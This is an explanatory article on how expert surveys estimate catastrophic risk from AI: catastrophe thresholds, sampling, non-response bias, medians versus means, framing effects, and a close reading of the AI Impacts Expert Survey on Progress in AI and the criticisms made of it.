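# How expert opinion on catastrophic risk from AI is surveyed, and which disciplines take part

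## What the surveys ask and how agreement is calculated

In expert surveys on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI), researchers ask specialists how likely AI is to cause a disaster for whole societies or for humanity. For example, people might use AI systems to design biological weapons or write malicious software, a system might pursue goals its makers never intended, or humans might permanently lose control over machines more capable than they are. No such disaster has happened, and specialists disagree widely about how probable one is.

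An early survey, *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), asked participants at a conference in Oxford in July 2008 for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100, including wars, pandemics and killings by superintelligent AI. Later studies are larger and more formal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) collected answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading AI journal. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) had 272 specialists rate 24 risks. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the views of a standing panel of AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments.

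### Why researchers turn to opinion

For many hazards, an analyst can start by counting past events. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) counted four major natural pandemics in the last hundred years, a rate of 4% a year. If every year carries the same risk, the chance of at least one such pandemic in ten years is 1 − (1 − 0.04)<sup>10</sup>, or 33.5%. Six forecasters then gave their own estimates, which ranged from 10% to 30%, with an aggregate of 22%. They still relied on opinion, but they could compare their estimates with a figure based on past pandemics.

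For an AI catastrophe the count is zero, so the same formula gives a chance of zero over any period. That result is worthless because the record up to now would be the same whether AI will always be harmless or a dangerous system is five years away. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* makes the same point about extreme risks in general: the most severe catastrophes have never happened, so their rate cannot be calculated from past events.

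Analysts can estimate the probability of events that nobody has observed. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to larger ones. When an unprecedented event would need several steps, each with precedents, analysts can estimate the probability of each step and multiply. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 66 sources that used these and other methods in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*. The results are less objective than they look. Two sets of researchers applied the same simple model to the risk of a pandemic starting from laboratory work on influenza, and their probabilities differed by a factor of more than ten million. The problem was worse for AI, because every source in the review that discussed it relied at least partly on opinion unsupported by any specific model, data or formal argument.

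AI lacks a reference class, the set of past cases from which an analyst takes a rate, as an insurer estimates a driver's accident risk from the accidents of similar drivers. People have proposed substitutes, such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that none of these bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The estimate also depends heavily on the choice of substitute. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, tried several substitutes and several ways of interpreting them. The resulting starting estimates for human extinction by 2070 from artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

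Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that experts' probabilities are guesses and that governments should not base policy on them. They argue, partly on political grounds, that a state owes people a justification for restricting what they may do, and that a guess does not provide one. Their argument seems right about the method but less decisive about the policy. A government that rejects every estimate must still decide how much effort the danger deserves, and any decision will fit some probabilities better than others. The argument does imply that a survey of this kind measures belief. Saeri and colleagues write that their own figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

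Collecting what experts have already said in public is easier than surveying them. Many researchers have given a "p(doom)", their probability that AI ends in disaster. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%, with Yann LeCun, for whom it is effectively zero. These two estimates show the ends of a range, but not how many specialists are near either end. They may also refer to different events, since "doom", as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains, can mean human extinction, a permanent loss of human power or the collapse of civilisation. Researchers can avoid both problems by putting one precise question to a known group.

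### The harm, the time span and the people

Survey designers must decide which harms count, by when they must happen, and whose opinions to collect. The review *Extinction of the human species* gives a definition of existential risk, which covers premature extinction and the permanent, drastic destruction of humanity's potential, but finds no single crisp definition of global catastrophic risk. Each research team has therefore chosen its own catastrophe threshold, the minimum harm its survey counts as a catastrophe.

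The table lists the main thresholds from most to least severe. "Extinction-level outcome" in the top row means human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power over the future.

| Harm that counts | Time span | Respondents | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction-level outcome: "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | No end date in two versions of the question; within the next 100 years in a third | AI authors | Grace and colleagues |
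| Deaths, within a span of five years, of more than 10% of those living when it began (about 800 million people) | By 2030, by 2050 or by 2100 | AI experts, superforecasters, the public | Forecasting Research Institute |
| More than 1 million deaths, or more than $100 billion of financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as a global collapse of democracy | Within five years, 2025 to 2030 | Specialists in AI risk | Saeri and colleagues |
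| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | By the end of 2050 | AI experts, superforecasters, the public | Forecasting Research Institute |

"Five years" has two meanings in the table. For the Forecasting Research Institute, the deaths must occur within a five-year period, which may begin decades from now. For Saeri and colleagues, five years is the deadline for the catastrophe.

For Saeri and colleagues, a million deaths is enough to count as a catastrophe, while some forecasting tournaments set the threshold at a tenth of humanity, about 800 times as many. Any event that kills 800 million people also kills a million, so a consistent respondent can never give the larger event a higher probability and will usually give it a much lower one. Saeri and colleagues warn about this effect. Their experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks if governments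 and companies take no new precautions. In the tournaments with the higher threshold, estimates for the same year ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. A reader who did not know the definitions would think that the two groups of experts disagreed sharply. Some of the gap may reflect real disagreement, since the groups differ too, but an unknown and probably large part of it comes from the difference in the questions.

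Studies that ask the same people about more than one threshold give better evidence of the threshold's effect. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, the median by 2050 was 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly. Depending on the threshold, someone could quote the same panel as expecting an AI disaster by 2050 or as thinking one very unlikely.

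No fixed factor converts an estimate for one threshold into an estimate for another. Sandberg and Bostrom asked about at least a million dead, at least a billion dead, and extinction. For the worst natural pandemic of the century, the medians were 60%, 5% and 0.05%, a fall by a factor of 1,200. For superintelligent AI they were 10%, 5% and 5%. The participants seem to have thought that an AI able to kill a billion people could well kill everyone. These figures are rough because Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, some of which may have stood for zero. The factor also depends on who answers. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, according to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median specialist gave 20% for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and 6% for extinction, a ratio of about three to one. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%, a ratio of nine to one.

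An outcome that meets one definition also does not always meet the less severe ones. If humans lost all say over the future but all went on living in comfort, the outcome would be extinction-level under Grace and colleagues' definition but would not meet a definition based on deaths. A respondent can therefore give an extinction-level outcome a higher probability than the death of a tenth of humanity without contradiction. A crash that wiped out $100 billion and physically harmed no one would meet Saeri and colleagues' threshold but neither of the two above it.

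Dates raise the same difficulty to a lesser degree. Under rapid progress, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert put the risk of losing a tenth of humanity to AI at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. The formula for pandemics can't reliably convert between these dates because it assumes an equal risk in every year, and experts on AI do not. Under slow progress, the median was 0.08% by 2030, which at a constant yearly rate would give roughly 0.5% by 2050, but the panel's estimate was 1%. A deadline can also make hardly any difference. The median answer to Grace and colleagues' question was 5% both with and without the words "within the next 100 years".

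The 10% risk by 2100 applies only if AI progresses rapidly, a condition that is easy to leave out when quoting the figure. Calculating an overall probability would require weighting the risk in each imagined future by how likely that future is.

### Invitations, silence and wording

A survey can record the opinions only of the people researchers invite, whom they may draw from a list called a sampling frame. Grace and colleagues built theirs from everyone who had published in 2022 at any of five AI conferences or in one AI journal. An epidemiologist or a scholar of nuclear strategy who has thought hard about AI but published elsewhere is not on that list. Where no list of the relevant experts exists, researchers often ask some experts to recommend others, which is called snowballing. Baret, Révai and colleagues, who collected expert judgements of AI's abilities for the Organisation for Economic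 Co-operation and Development, used snowballing and searches to find the roughly 170 computer scientists they approached, 119 of whom were recommended by a small core group. Snowballing is practical but risks a biased sample, because people tend to know and recommend those who think as they do.

Most people invited to take a survey don't respond. The response rate is the share who do, and it depends on how invitations and responses are counted. Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names and found 20,066 email addresses, of which 1,607 failed, leaving 18,459 working addresses. Their 2,778 responses amount to 15% of the working addresses, 14% of all addresses and 13% of the names. Counting only finished questionnaires lowers the 15% to 14%. These differences are small, but they grow when a study counts everyone who opened the first page, so comparing response rates between studies requires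 knowing how each one counted.

A low response rate biases a survey's results only if the people who do not reply hold different views from those who do. This error is called non-response bias. Suppose that 15% of those invited reply, and 40% of them put the risk at 10% or more. If none of the other 85% would have said the same, the true share among everyone invited is 6%. If all of them would have, it is 91%. Neither extreme is believable, but the replies alone cannot rule out a share well above or below 40%. Researchers therefore look for indirect evidence. Grace and colleagues used public data to compare samples of responders and non-responders, and found that people who worked in industry were only 61% as likely to reply as the average person. Such comparisons can show that industry researchers or women are underrepresented, but not what the people who did not reply think.

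Elicitation is how researchers obtain a judgement, often a probability, from a respondent. In the simplest form, which Baret and colleagues call a one-shot survey, each expert fills in a questionnaire alone and the researchers average the results. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own answers, over two or more rounds. This exchange can remove disagreements caused by misreading a question. It can also lead experts to conform when they had good reason to differ, though anonymity should make that less likely. Experts may also not revise their answers at all. When Baret and colleagues held an online meeting after their survey, experts often said how they would change their ratings, but none went back to the form to do so.

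The wording of a question can greatly change the answers. Grace and colleagues cite a case in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI, and those who first saw example odds for other improbable events gave estimates almost a million times lower than those who did not. Grace and colleagues think technical training may partly protect their own respondents from this effect, which is plausible, but readers still shouldn't treat a single percentage given under one wording as an expert's fixed view.

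### Measures of agreement

After collecting the answers, researchers have to summarize them in a few numbers. Suppose ten experts answer the same question about a catastrophe with probabilities of 0, 0.1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 90%.

The median is the middle answer or, with an even number of answers, the point halfway between the middle two. Here both middle answers are 5%, so the median is 5%. Reports often attribute it to "the median expert", which refers to a position in the ordering, not a particular person. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number, which here is 183.1 divided by 10, or 18.3%. The two highest answers contribute 140 of the 183.1. If the expert who said 90% had said 20%, the mean would have dropped to 11.3% and the median would not have changed. A third option is to count how many experts meet a chosen cut-off. Here, four of the ten put the risk at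 10% or more.

So three newspapers could accurately report that the typical expert sees a one-in-twenty chance of catastrophe, that experts on average put the chance at 18%, and that four in ten experts think the chance is at least 10%. A reader of all three might suppose that they came from different surveys. The share of experts also changes with the wording and the cut-off. Only three of the ten experts put the chance at more than 10%, because one said exactly 10%, and with a cut-off of 5% the share rises to six in ten.

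Real answers can look much like the invented ones. On the main extinction-level question of Grace and colleagues, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. When a few people give very high probabilities and most give low ones, the mean is far above the median, and which of the two to prefer depends on the purpose. The median shows where the middle of the profession stands. In the invented example, it would be 5% whether the four most worried experts said 11% or 99%. For someone who has to weigh a possible loss and trusts every expert equally, those high answers ought to count, and the mean includes them. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* answers. Samotsvety used it for pandemics. It reduces the influence of very high answers but greatly increases that of very low ones. In the invented example, one expert's answer of 0% lowers the geometric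 mean from about 5.5% to zero.

The interquartile range, unlike these numbers, measures how far apart the experts are. It runs from the answer a quarter of the way up the ordering to the answer three quarters of the way up, so it covers the middle half of the group. For the ten experts it runs from 1% to 20%, though statistical programs use slightly different rules and may shift both ends a little. This is a wide range for a middle half, since the person at the top of it considers the catastrophe twenty times as likely as the person at the bottom.

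Disagreement between experts is only part of the uncertainty, because each expert may also be unsure of their own forecast. An expert who answers 5% may hold that figure firmly, or may find anything from 0.5% to 30% plausible and write 5% because the form allows only one number. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) separated these two sources of uncertainty across all the questions that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had answered. Experts' own uncertainty accounted for roughly half of the total variation in their forecasts, and disagreement among them for the other half.

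Medians can also be a problem when a report builds one estimate out of several. Beard and colleagues point out that the median chance that superintelligence arrives, multiplied by the median chance that it would then cause extinction, can differ substantially from the group's median for extinction by superintelligence. Suppose one person thinks arrival is 10% likely and extinction after it 90% likely, a second says 50% and 2%, and a third says 90% and 10%. The separate medians are 50% and 10%, and their product is 5%. But the three people's overall estimates are 9%, 1% and 9%, with a median of 9%.

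Many surveys report the share of respondents who agree with a statement instead of asking for probabilities. Statements are quick to answer, and respondents may not feel able to give a precise estimate. But people who agree with the same statement can hold very different views. Nine of the ten invented experts could agree that "AI could cause a catastrophe", with probabilities ranging from one in a thousand to nine in ten. One or two would agree that "AI is likely to cause a catastrophe".

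Finally, researchers may set a consensus rule before they see any answers, so that nobody can later choose a definition of agreement to suit the results. Saeri and colleagues did this for ratings on a five-point scale, where consensus required, among other things, that at least 90% of answers lie within one point of the median. They applied no such rule to the probabilities of harm. Whether a group has reached consensus depends on how strict the rule is. Seven of the ten experts are within five percentage points of the median. That would count as a consensus at 5% if the rule required seven in ten, even though the other three answered 20%, 50% and 90%, but not if it required nine in ten.

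### Whether the risk exists, how large it is, and whether experts are right

The sentence "experts agree about the risk from AI" may mean that they agree there is a risk or that they agree how large it is. Readers may also take it, without noticing, to mean that the experts are right. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

Nine of the ten experts give a probability above zero, so they almost all agree that the risk exists. This agreement is weak, because careful people hesitate to call almost anything impossible. It is more informative to count a risk only if its probability reaches a minimum, such as 1% or 5%, but the level of agreement then depends largely on the minimum chosen. An expert who says 0.1% might sincerely tell a journalist that the risk is real and a colleague that it is negligible.

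The ten do not agree at all on the size of the risk. The highest answer is 900 times the lowest one above zero. The 2022 tournament tested whether a gap like this would close if each side heard the other's arguments. Specialists and superforecasters had four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side had materially moved the other by the end. Grace and colleagues reasonably infer from the spread among their own respondents that there is no strong evidence, understood by all experts, that an extreme outcome is certain or impossible.

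If all ten had instead said 5%, they would agree perfectly that the risk exists and on how large it is, but they could all be wrong. The argument that a crowd tends towards the truth assumes, as Beard and colleagues explain, that each person is somewhat more likely to judge correctly than not, and that people judge independently, so that their errors cancel. Researchers on AI risk read the same papers and meet at the same conferences, so they may share errors. Surveying more of them would not correct a shared error, but it would make the average look more certain.

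Ordinary forecasts can be checked against what happens. If it rains on about three in ten of the days for which a forecaster gave a 30% chance of rain, the forecaster's probabilities deserve trust. For existential risks, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes feedback on accuracy as slow and good proxies for long-run outcomes as hard to find. A survey team can check how well the same people forecast nearer events, such as elections or the next milestones in AI, and hope that the skill carries over.

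Narayanan and Kapoor show how little such a record could establish about rare events, even with no difference in subject matter. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and always states it, and another who is just as well informed but never goes below 1%. The second forecaster will overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. For the first to have a 95% chance of the better score, an observer would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, a standard scoring rule, and a trillion under the Brier score, another standard rule. Underestimates are easy to catch, since a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that published estimates are too high for this reason, among others. Their calculation does not establish that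 the estimates are too high, only that no track record a person could accumulate would reveal it if they were.

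## Large surveys asking AI authors for probabilities

In January 2024 newspapers reported that AI researchers put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 5%. The figure came from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace directed for the research organisation AI Impacts in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions in the 2023 round repeat those from 2016 and 2022, so readers can compare answers across years.

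The sampling frame changed between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. In 2022, AI Impacts wrote to a random half of the researchers who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, because another survey was using the other half. It received 738 responses, a response rate of 17%. In 2023, it added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, and stopped leaving out half of the researchers. This raised responses to 2,778, a rate of 15%. Those who had published at NeurIPS or ICML gave much the same answers as the rest, so the wider frame probably does not explain the differences between the two years.

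AI Impacts does not appear to have published the 2024 results by December 2026. Grace describes them as "coming soon" in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, which dates from around October 2025, when the 2023 paper came out in a journal.

The best-known figures are therefore opinions from October 2023, less than a year after the launch of ChatGPT. Researchers still use them because they have nothing newer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) takes the 2023 survey as its baseline but notes how far AI had advanced since then. There is weak evidence that opinion has also moved. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, when Grace and colleagues asked what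 rate of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic, 35% chose a slower one and 39% a faster one. The questions and samples differ, so the comparison can't establish a trend.

### How the 2023 round worked

Grace and colleagues wanted a high response rate, and they wanted people to decide whether to take part without knowing that the survey would ask about catastrophe. They announced the survey by email, then tested whether payment helped by offering $50 to 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the researchers offered $50 to everyone, including the unpaid group. They sent most invitations on 15 October, followed by four reminders, and closed the survey on 24 October. They estimated that the median time to complete it was 16 minutes.

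The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. It also linked to earlier rounds and gave some of the organisers' names and affiliations, so a curious recipient could have worked out more.

The questionnaire had far more questions than anyone would answer in fifteen minutes, so each respondent followed a random path through it, and most questions reached only 5% to 50% of respondents. On several topics, randomly assigned groups also saw different wordings of nearly the same question, so any difference between their answers too large to be due to chance must come from the wording.

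### Four questions about the worst outcomes

Respondents who completed the survey answered two questions about outcomes as bad as extinction. For the one that everyone received, they were told to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

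For the other question, respondents gave the probability of an extinction-level outcome without being told to assume anything. The question had three versions. About half of the respondents were asked for the chance of "future AI advances causing" such an outcome. A quarter were asked for the chance of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing" it. The remaining quarter saw the first version with "within the next 100 years" added. The table gives the results Grace and colleagues report.

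| Question | 2022: median, mean (answers) | 2023: median, mean (answers) | Width of interquartile range, 2023 | Share giving 10% or more, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause an extinction-level outcome | 5%, 15.7% (149) | 5%, 16.2% (1,321) | 19 points | 47% |
| Inability to control AI causes one | 10%, 20.5% (162) | 10%, 19.4% (661) | 29 points | 51% |
| AI advances cause one within 100 years | Not asked | 5%, 14.4% (655) | 19.9 points | 41% |
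| "Extremely bad" long-run effect, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 5%, 14% (559) | 5%, 9% (2,704) | Not reported | 38% |

In 2016 AI Impacts asked only the last of these, and the median was again 5%.

For the three direct questions, the paper describes the shares in the last column in one place as people who gave more than 10% and in another as people who gave at least 10%. Only the second can be right, because the median answer to the question about control was 10%, and it would have been higher if 51% had given more than 10%.

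In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of this group still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. One in ten of all respondents gave it at least a 25% chance.

The median for the question about control is 10%, twice the median for the basic question, mostly because respondents gave round numbers. At least half of the answers to the basic question were 5% or lower and 47% were 10% or higher, so at most 3% lay in between. The median can therefore move from 5% to 10% when a few respondents in a hundred change their answers. The means are a better guide here. They differ by 3.2 percentage points with a standard error of about 1.2, so the difference is modest but probably not due to chance.

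The question about humans failing to control advanced AI received the higher probability, but it should have received the lower one because it describes a narrower event. Any catastrophe that comes from that failure is also a catastrophe caused by AI advances. Perhaps mentioning a route to disaster makes the disaster easier to picture. Each person saw only one version of the question, so no individual gave contradictory answers, but the group's answers were inconsistent in both 2022 and 2023.

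The last row is puzzling in a similar way. Its mean was 9%, against 14% to 19% for the direct questions, even though nearly the same people answered both. I would expect it to be at least as high, because "extremely bad" seems to cover at least as much as an extinction-level outcome, and assuming that very powerful machines will exist ought to raise the risk, unless respondents expected weaker systems to do the damage first. The format may be the reason. Dividing 100% among five outcomes shows respondents that each extra point for extinction must be taken from the others, which filling in a single box does not. The median was 5% in both cases, so it does not show the difference.

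Answers to the two repeated direct questions hardly changed between 2022 and 2023. On the question with five outcomes, the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. These results give little evidence that the profession became more afraid of extinction during the year ChatGPT made AI famous. Support for precaution did grow over the longer run. The share who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023.

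Grace and colleagues report that Baobao Zhang and colleagues put the five-outcome question to a similar group, 524 researchers from NeurIPS and ICML, in 2019. The researchers' median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 2%.

### What the framing experiments imply

In the survey's largest experiment on wording, Grace and colleagues asked in two ways when high-level machine intelligence would be feasible. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. Each respondent therefore gave three points, each pairing a year with a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve through each person's points and averaged the curves.

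If respondents had a settled view, the two methods would produce the same average curve. Instead, the group reached a 50% chance after 17 years when asked for the year that matched a fixed probability, and after 34 years when asked for the probability by a fixed year. The widely quoted date of 2047 combines the two results and differs from both.

A second comparison showed an even larger gap. Some respondents were asked when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others were asked the same about every *occupation*. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the dates should be close, but the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the dates differ. One possible explanation is that, before the question on all occupations, respondents had to consider four particular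 ones, including surgeon and AI researcher, and name one that would be among the last to be automated.

How analysts combine the answers also matters. *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a report by Tom Adamczewski published by AI Impacts (2024), describes several improvements to the original method of analysing such forecasts of dates. It also describes the code Adamczewski released so that others can run their own analyses.

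These problems affect changes in the forecasts less than the dates themselves. In 2022, the combined forecast put high-level machine intelligence 37 years away. A year later, even the question framing that produced later dates put it 34 years away. So respondents in 2023 did expect it sooner, even if the 2047 date is unreliable.

Nobody compared the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities versions on the extinction-level questions, so the effect there is unknown. Those questions ask for a probability, as the fixed-years version does, and that version drew lower probabilities for any given date. Asking "by what year does the risk reach 5%?" might therefore make AI authors sound more worried, but this is a guess. Other changes to the questions would make them sound less worried, as example odds for rare events did with the college graduates mentioned earlier.

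AI Impacts doubts that AI authors write 5% when they mean something tiny, because someone whose real estimate is one in a million, but who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would write 0 or 1. This seems right about rounding, but it doesn't address respondents who have no real estimate until the question makes them produce one. If a change of format can double the expected waiting time for a technology that these people help to build, their answers about the end of humanity are unlikely to be more stable. Grace and colleagues likewise write that such effects suggest that even the group's combined answer to any particular question is not an accurate guide. The survey gives decent evidence that the typical AI author would not call the risk negligible, but poor evidence for 5% over 2% or 10%.

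### Do the questions presuppose the danger?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the researchers invited in 2023, but he declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he says that many of the questions are written from the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk. Some require respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built, which not every researcher accepts, and almost any answer to such a question could then support an alarming conclusion.

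The question with five outcomes assumes that such machines will exist. A person who thinks them impossible has no natural way to answer it, and a reader who ignores this condition will overstate the result. The three direct questions contain no such condition. Anyone who thinks the whole idea is fantasy could answer 0%, and the median was still 5% or 10%, so the assumption cannot explain the headline figure.

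Dietterich also complains more broadly that asking about extinction suggests it is a serious possibility, and that the survey collects a number even from people who would never have raised the subject. This complaint is harder to answer, but some features of the questionnaire partly address it. AI Impacts points out that half of the respondents answered questions about more ordinary dangers, such as misinformation and inequality, before extinction came up. Respondents also did not simply endorse public alarm. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how far people's concerns about future risks from AI come from misunderstanding AI research, 55% said "almost entirely" or "to a large extent".

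Still, none of this measures how much the question itself adds to the concern respondents report. Researchers could test this by asking a random group to list and weigh the main consequences of AI in their own words, then counting how many mention anything like extinction. I expect few would, but the published rounds include no such test.

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that the survey encourages speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. One version of the direct question names a cause, the inability to control AI, and respondents gave that version a higher probability. More detail would therefore not necessarily have lowered the estimates, although "inability to control" barely specifies how extinction would happen.

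Dietterich also doubts that most respondents carried out a careful risk analysis, and would rather see money go to research on each risk and benefit. Grace does not dispute that the numbers are rough, but defends collecting them on narrower grounds. People often took comfort in assuming that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, and the survey shows that this assumption was false. Rough numbers are enough to show that, but not to determine whether the risk is 1% or 10%.

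### Skipped questions and unfinished surveys

Critics have noticed that only 149 of 738 respondents answered the basic extinction-level question in 2022, and that only about a quarter answered the version with a time limit in 2023. Most respondents never saw those versions, which were randomly assigned, so the low counts don't mean that most people refused to answer. Excluding a few special types of question, such as those on demographics, an average of 96% of the people who saw a question in 2023 answered it. For the most-skipped question, which was about the automation of AI researchers' own jobs, the figure was 90%.

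Some people also leave surveys halfway, and a worst-case calculation shows how far their missing answers could move the median. If a share *r* of a group answers, the median of the whole group is lowest when every missing answer would have been below all the others, and highest when every missing answer would have been above them. These two limits are the answers (*r* − ½)/*r* and ½/*r* of the way up the ordered list of answers received. With *r* = 0.8, for example, the median of the whole group lies between the answers 37.5% and 62.5% of the way up.

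In 2023, 95% of respondents finished the survey, so the lower limit for the median is the answer about 47% of the way up the ranking from lowest to highest. AI Impacts did a similar calculation that allowed for both people who dropped out and skipped questions, and found that the answer 45% of the way up was still 5%. Missing answers within the survey therefore can't explain the 2023 result.

The 2022 round is more vulnerable to bias from dropouts, because only 73% of its respondents finished. If everyone who left had a lower estimate than everyone who finished, the median for the whole group would be at about the 32nd percentile of the recorded answers, which could well be under 5%. Not everyone who left had low estimates, however, and the 2023 round produced almost the same figures even though hardly anyone dropped out.

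Another 492 people opened the 2023 survey and left without answering anything. They could have seen at most three pages, and only the third mentions extinction. Among those who responded, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. On the extreme assumption that all 492 would have given it a lower chance, that share would fall to 49% and the median estimate to just under 5%.

### The 85% who did not respond

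The same formula gives no useful limits when applied to people who never took part. With *r* = 0.15, the lower limit is below the bottom of the list and the upper limit is above the top. The median of all the authors that AI Impacts reached could be 0% if everyone who didn't respond thought the risk was zero, or 100% if they all thought doom was certain. A worst-case bound can narrow the range for a median only when more than half of the group has answered, which almost never happens in surveys of this size. A 15% response rate is still respectable for such a large survey. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, and in which surveys with over 20,000 invitations could expect about 10%. A later University College London survey of AI researchers, which the next section covers, got 4%.

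The median probability of an extremely bad outcome among all authors reached is at least 5% only if nearly half of the nonrespondents would also give at least 5%. Respondents were 15% of the authors reached, and 58% of them gave a probability of at least 5%, so they contribute 0.15 × 58, or 8.7 percentage points, to the share among all authors. For that share to reach half, the other 85% must contribute the remaining 41.3 points, which requires 41.3/0.85, or 48.6%, of them to give at least 5%.

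The gap between 58% and 49% is small. It would arise, for instance, if about one in six non-respondents had stayed away because they think the risk is below 5%, while the rest resembled the respondents. A gap of that size would lower the median slightly, for example to 3%, but it would take a much larger one to bring the median close to zero. Non-response is therefore a serious problem for the claim that the median is 5%, and a lesser one for the claim that the typical AI author sees more than a negligible risk.

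There is very little evidence on how many people refuse because of their opinions. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who did not want to take part a link where they could say why. Twelve replied, out of tens of thousands of invitations. Two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent what they expected such research to lead to, such as campaigns to slow AI down or attention going to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems". Grace thinks it unlikely that even a tenth of those who decline do so on such grounds. Two in twelve is also the proportion at which the median starts to fall, but the sample is too small to support either side.

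Selection could also work in the opposite direction, with worried people more likely to respond. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives an idea of how strong this effect can be. People who had chosen to attend the event at Harvard University answered a question adapted from the basic one in the AI Impacts survey. Before the event, their mean answer was 50.5% and their median was in the 40% to 60% range. The paper attributes the gap between these figures and the AI authors' 5% partly to self-selection and partly to other differences, including changed wording and the two years between the surveys. An open call for opinions on AI risk could have attracted a similar crowd, which is the main reason to write to named individuals from a list and keep the invitation vague.

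Some people may have guessed the survey's subject despite the vague invitation. Grace accepts that AI safety specialists probably respond more often, and reports that a few people wrote in to check that colleagues interested in safety had been invited. But specialists are few. When AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of machines smarter than humans, only 10.3% chose the top answer, "a great deal", which the form illustrated with the words "This has been a particular interest of mine". That group presumably includes almost all the specialists, along with some non-specialists. In 2022 AI Impacts also sent invitations under various logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation known for its warnings about AI. Response rates before reminders were similar across the logos, at 8% to 9%, though Grace was changing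 other things at the same time and does not present this as a careful experiment.

Response rates by group provide firmer evidence. Grace and colleagues compared 369 responders with 589 non-responders and found that people in industry, women, people with at least 1,000 citations and, to a lesser extent, people in Asia were less likely to respond. These differences matter if the groups also hold different views.

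- Industry and academia had the same median for an extinction-level outcome, 5%.
- Among respondents with at least 1,000 citations, 59% gave an extremely bad outcome 5% or more, almost exactly the share among all respondents. For people who had spent 20 years or more in their field it was 48%.
- Women expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but made up only about a tenth of the authors.
- Respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia had a median of 10%, against 5% for those from Europe and North America.

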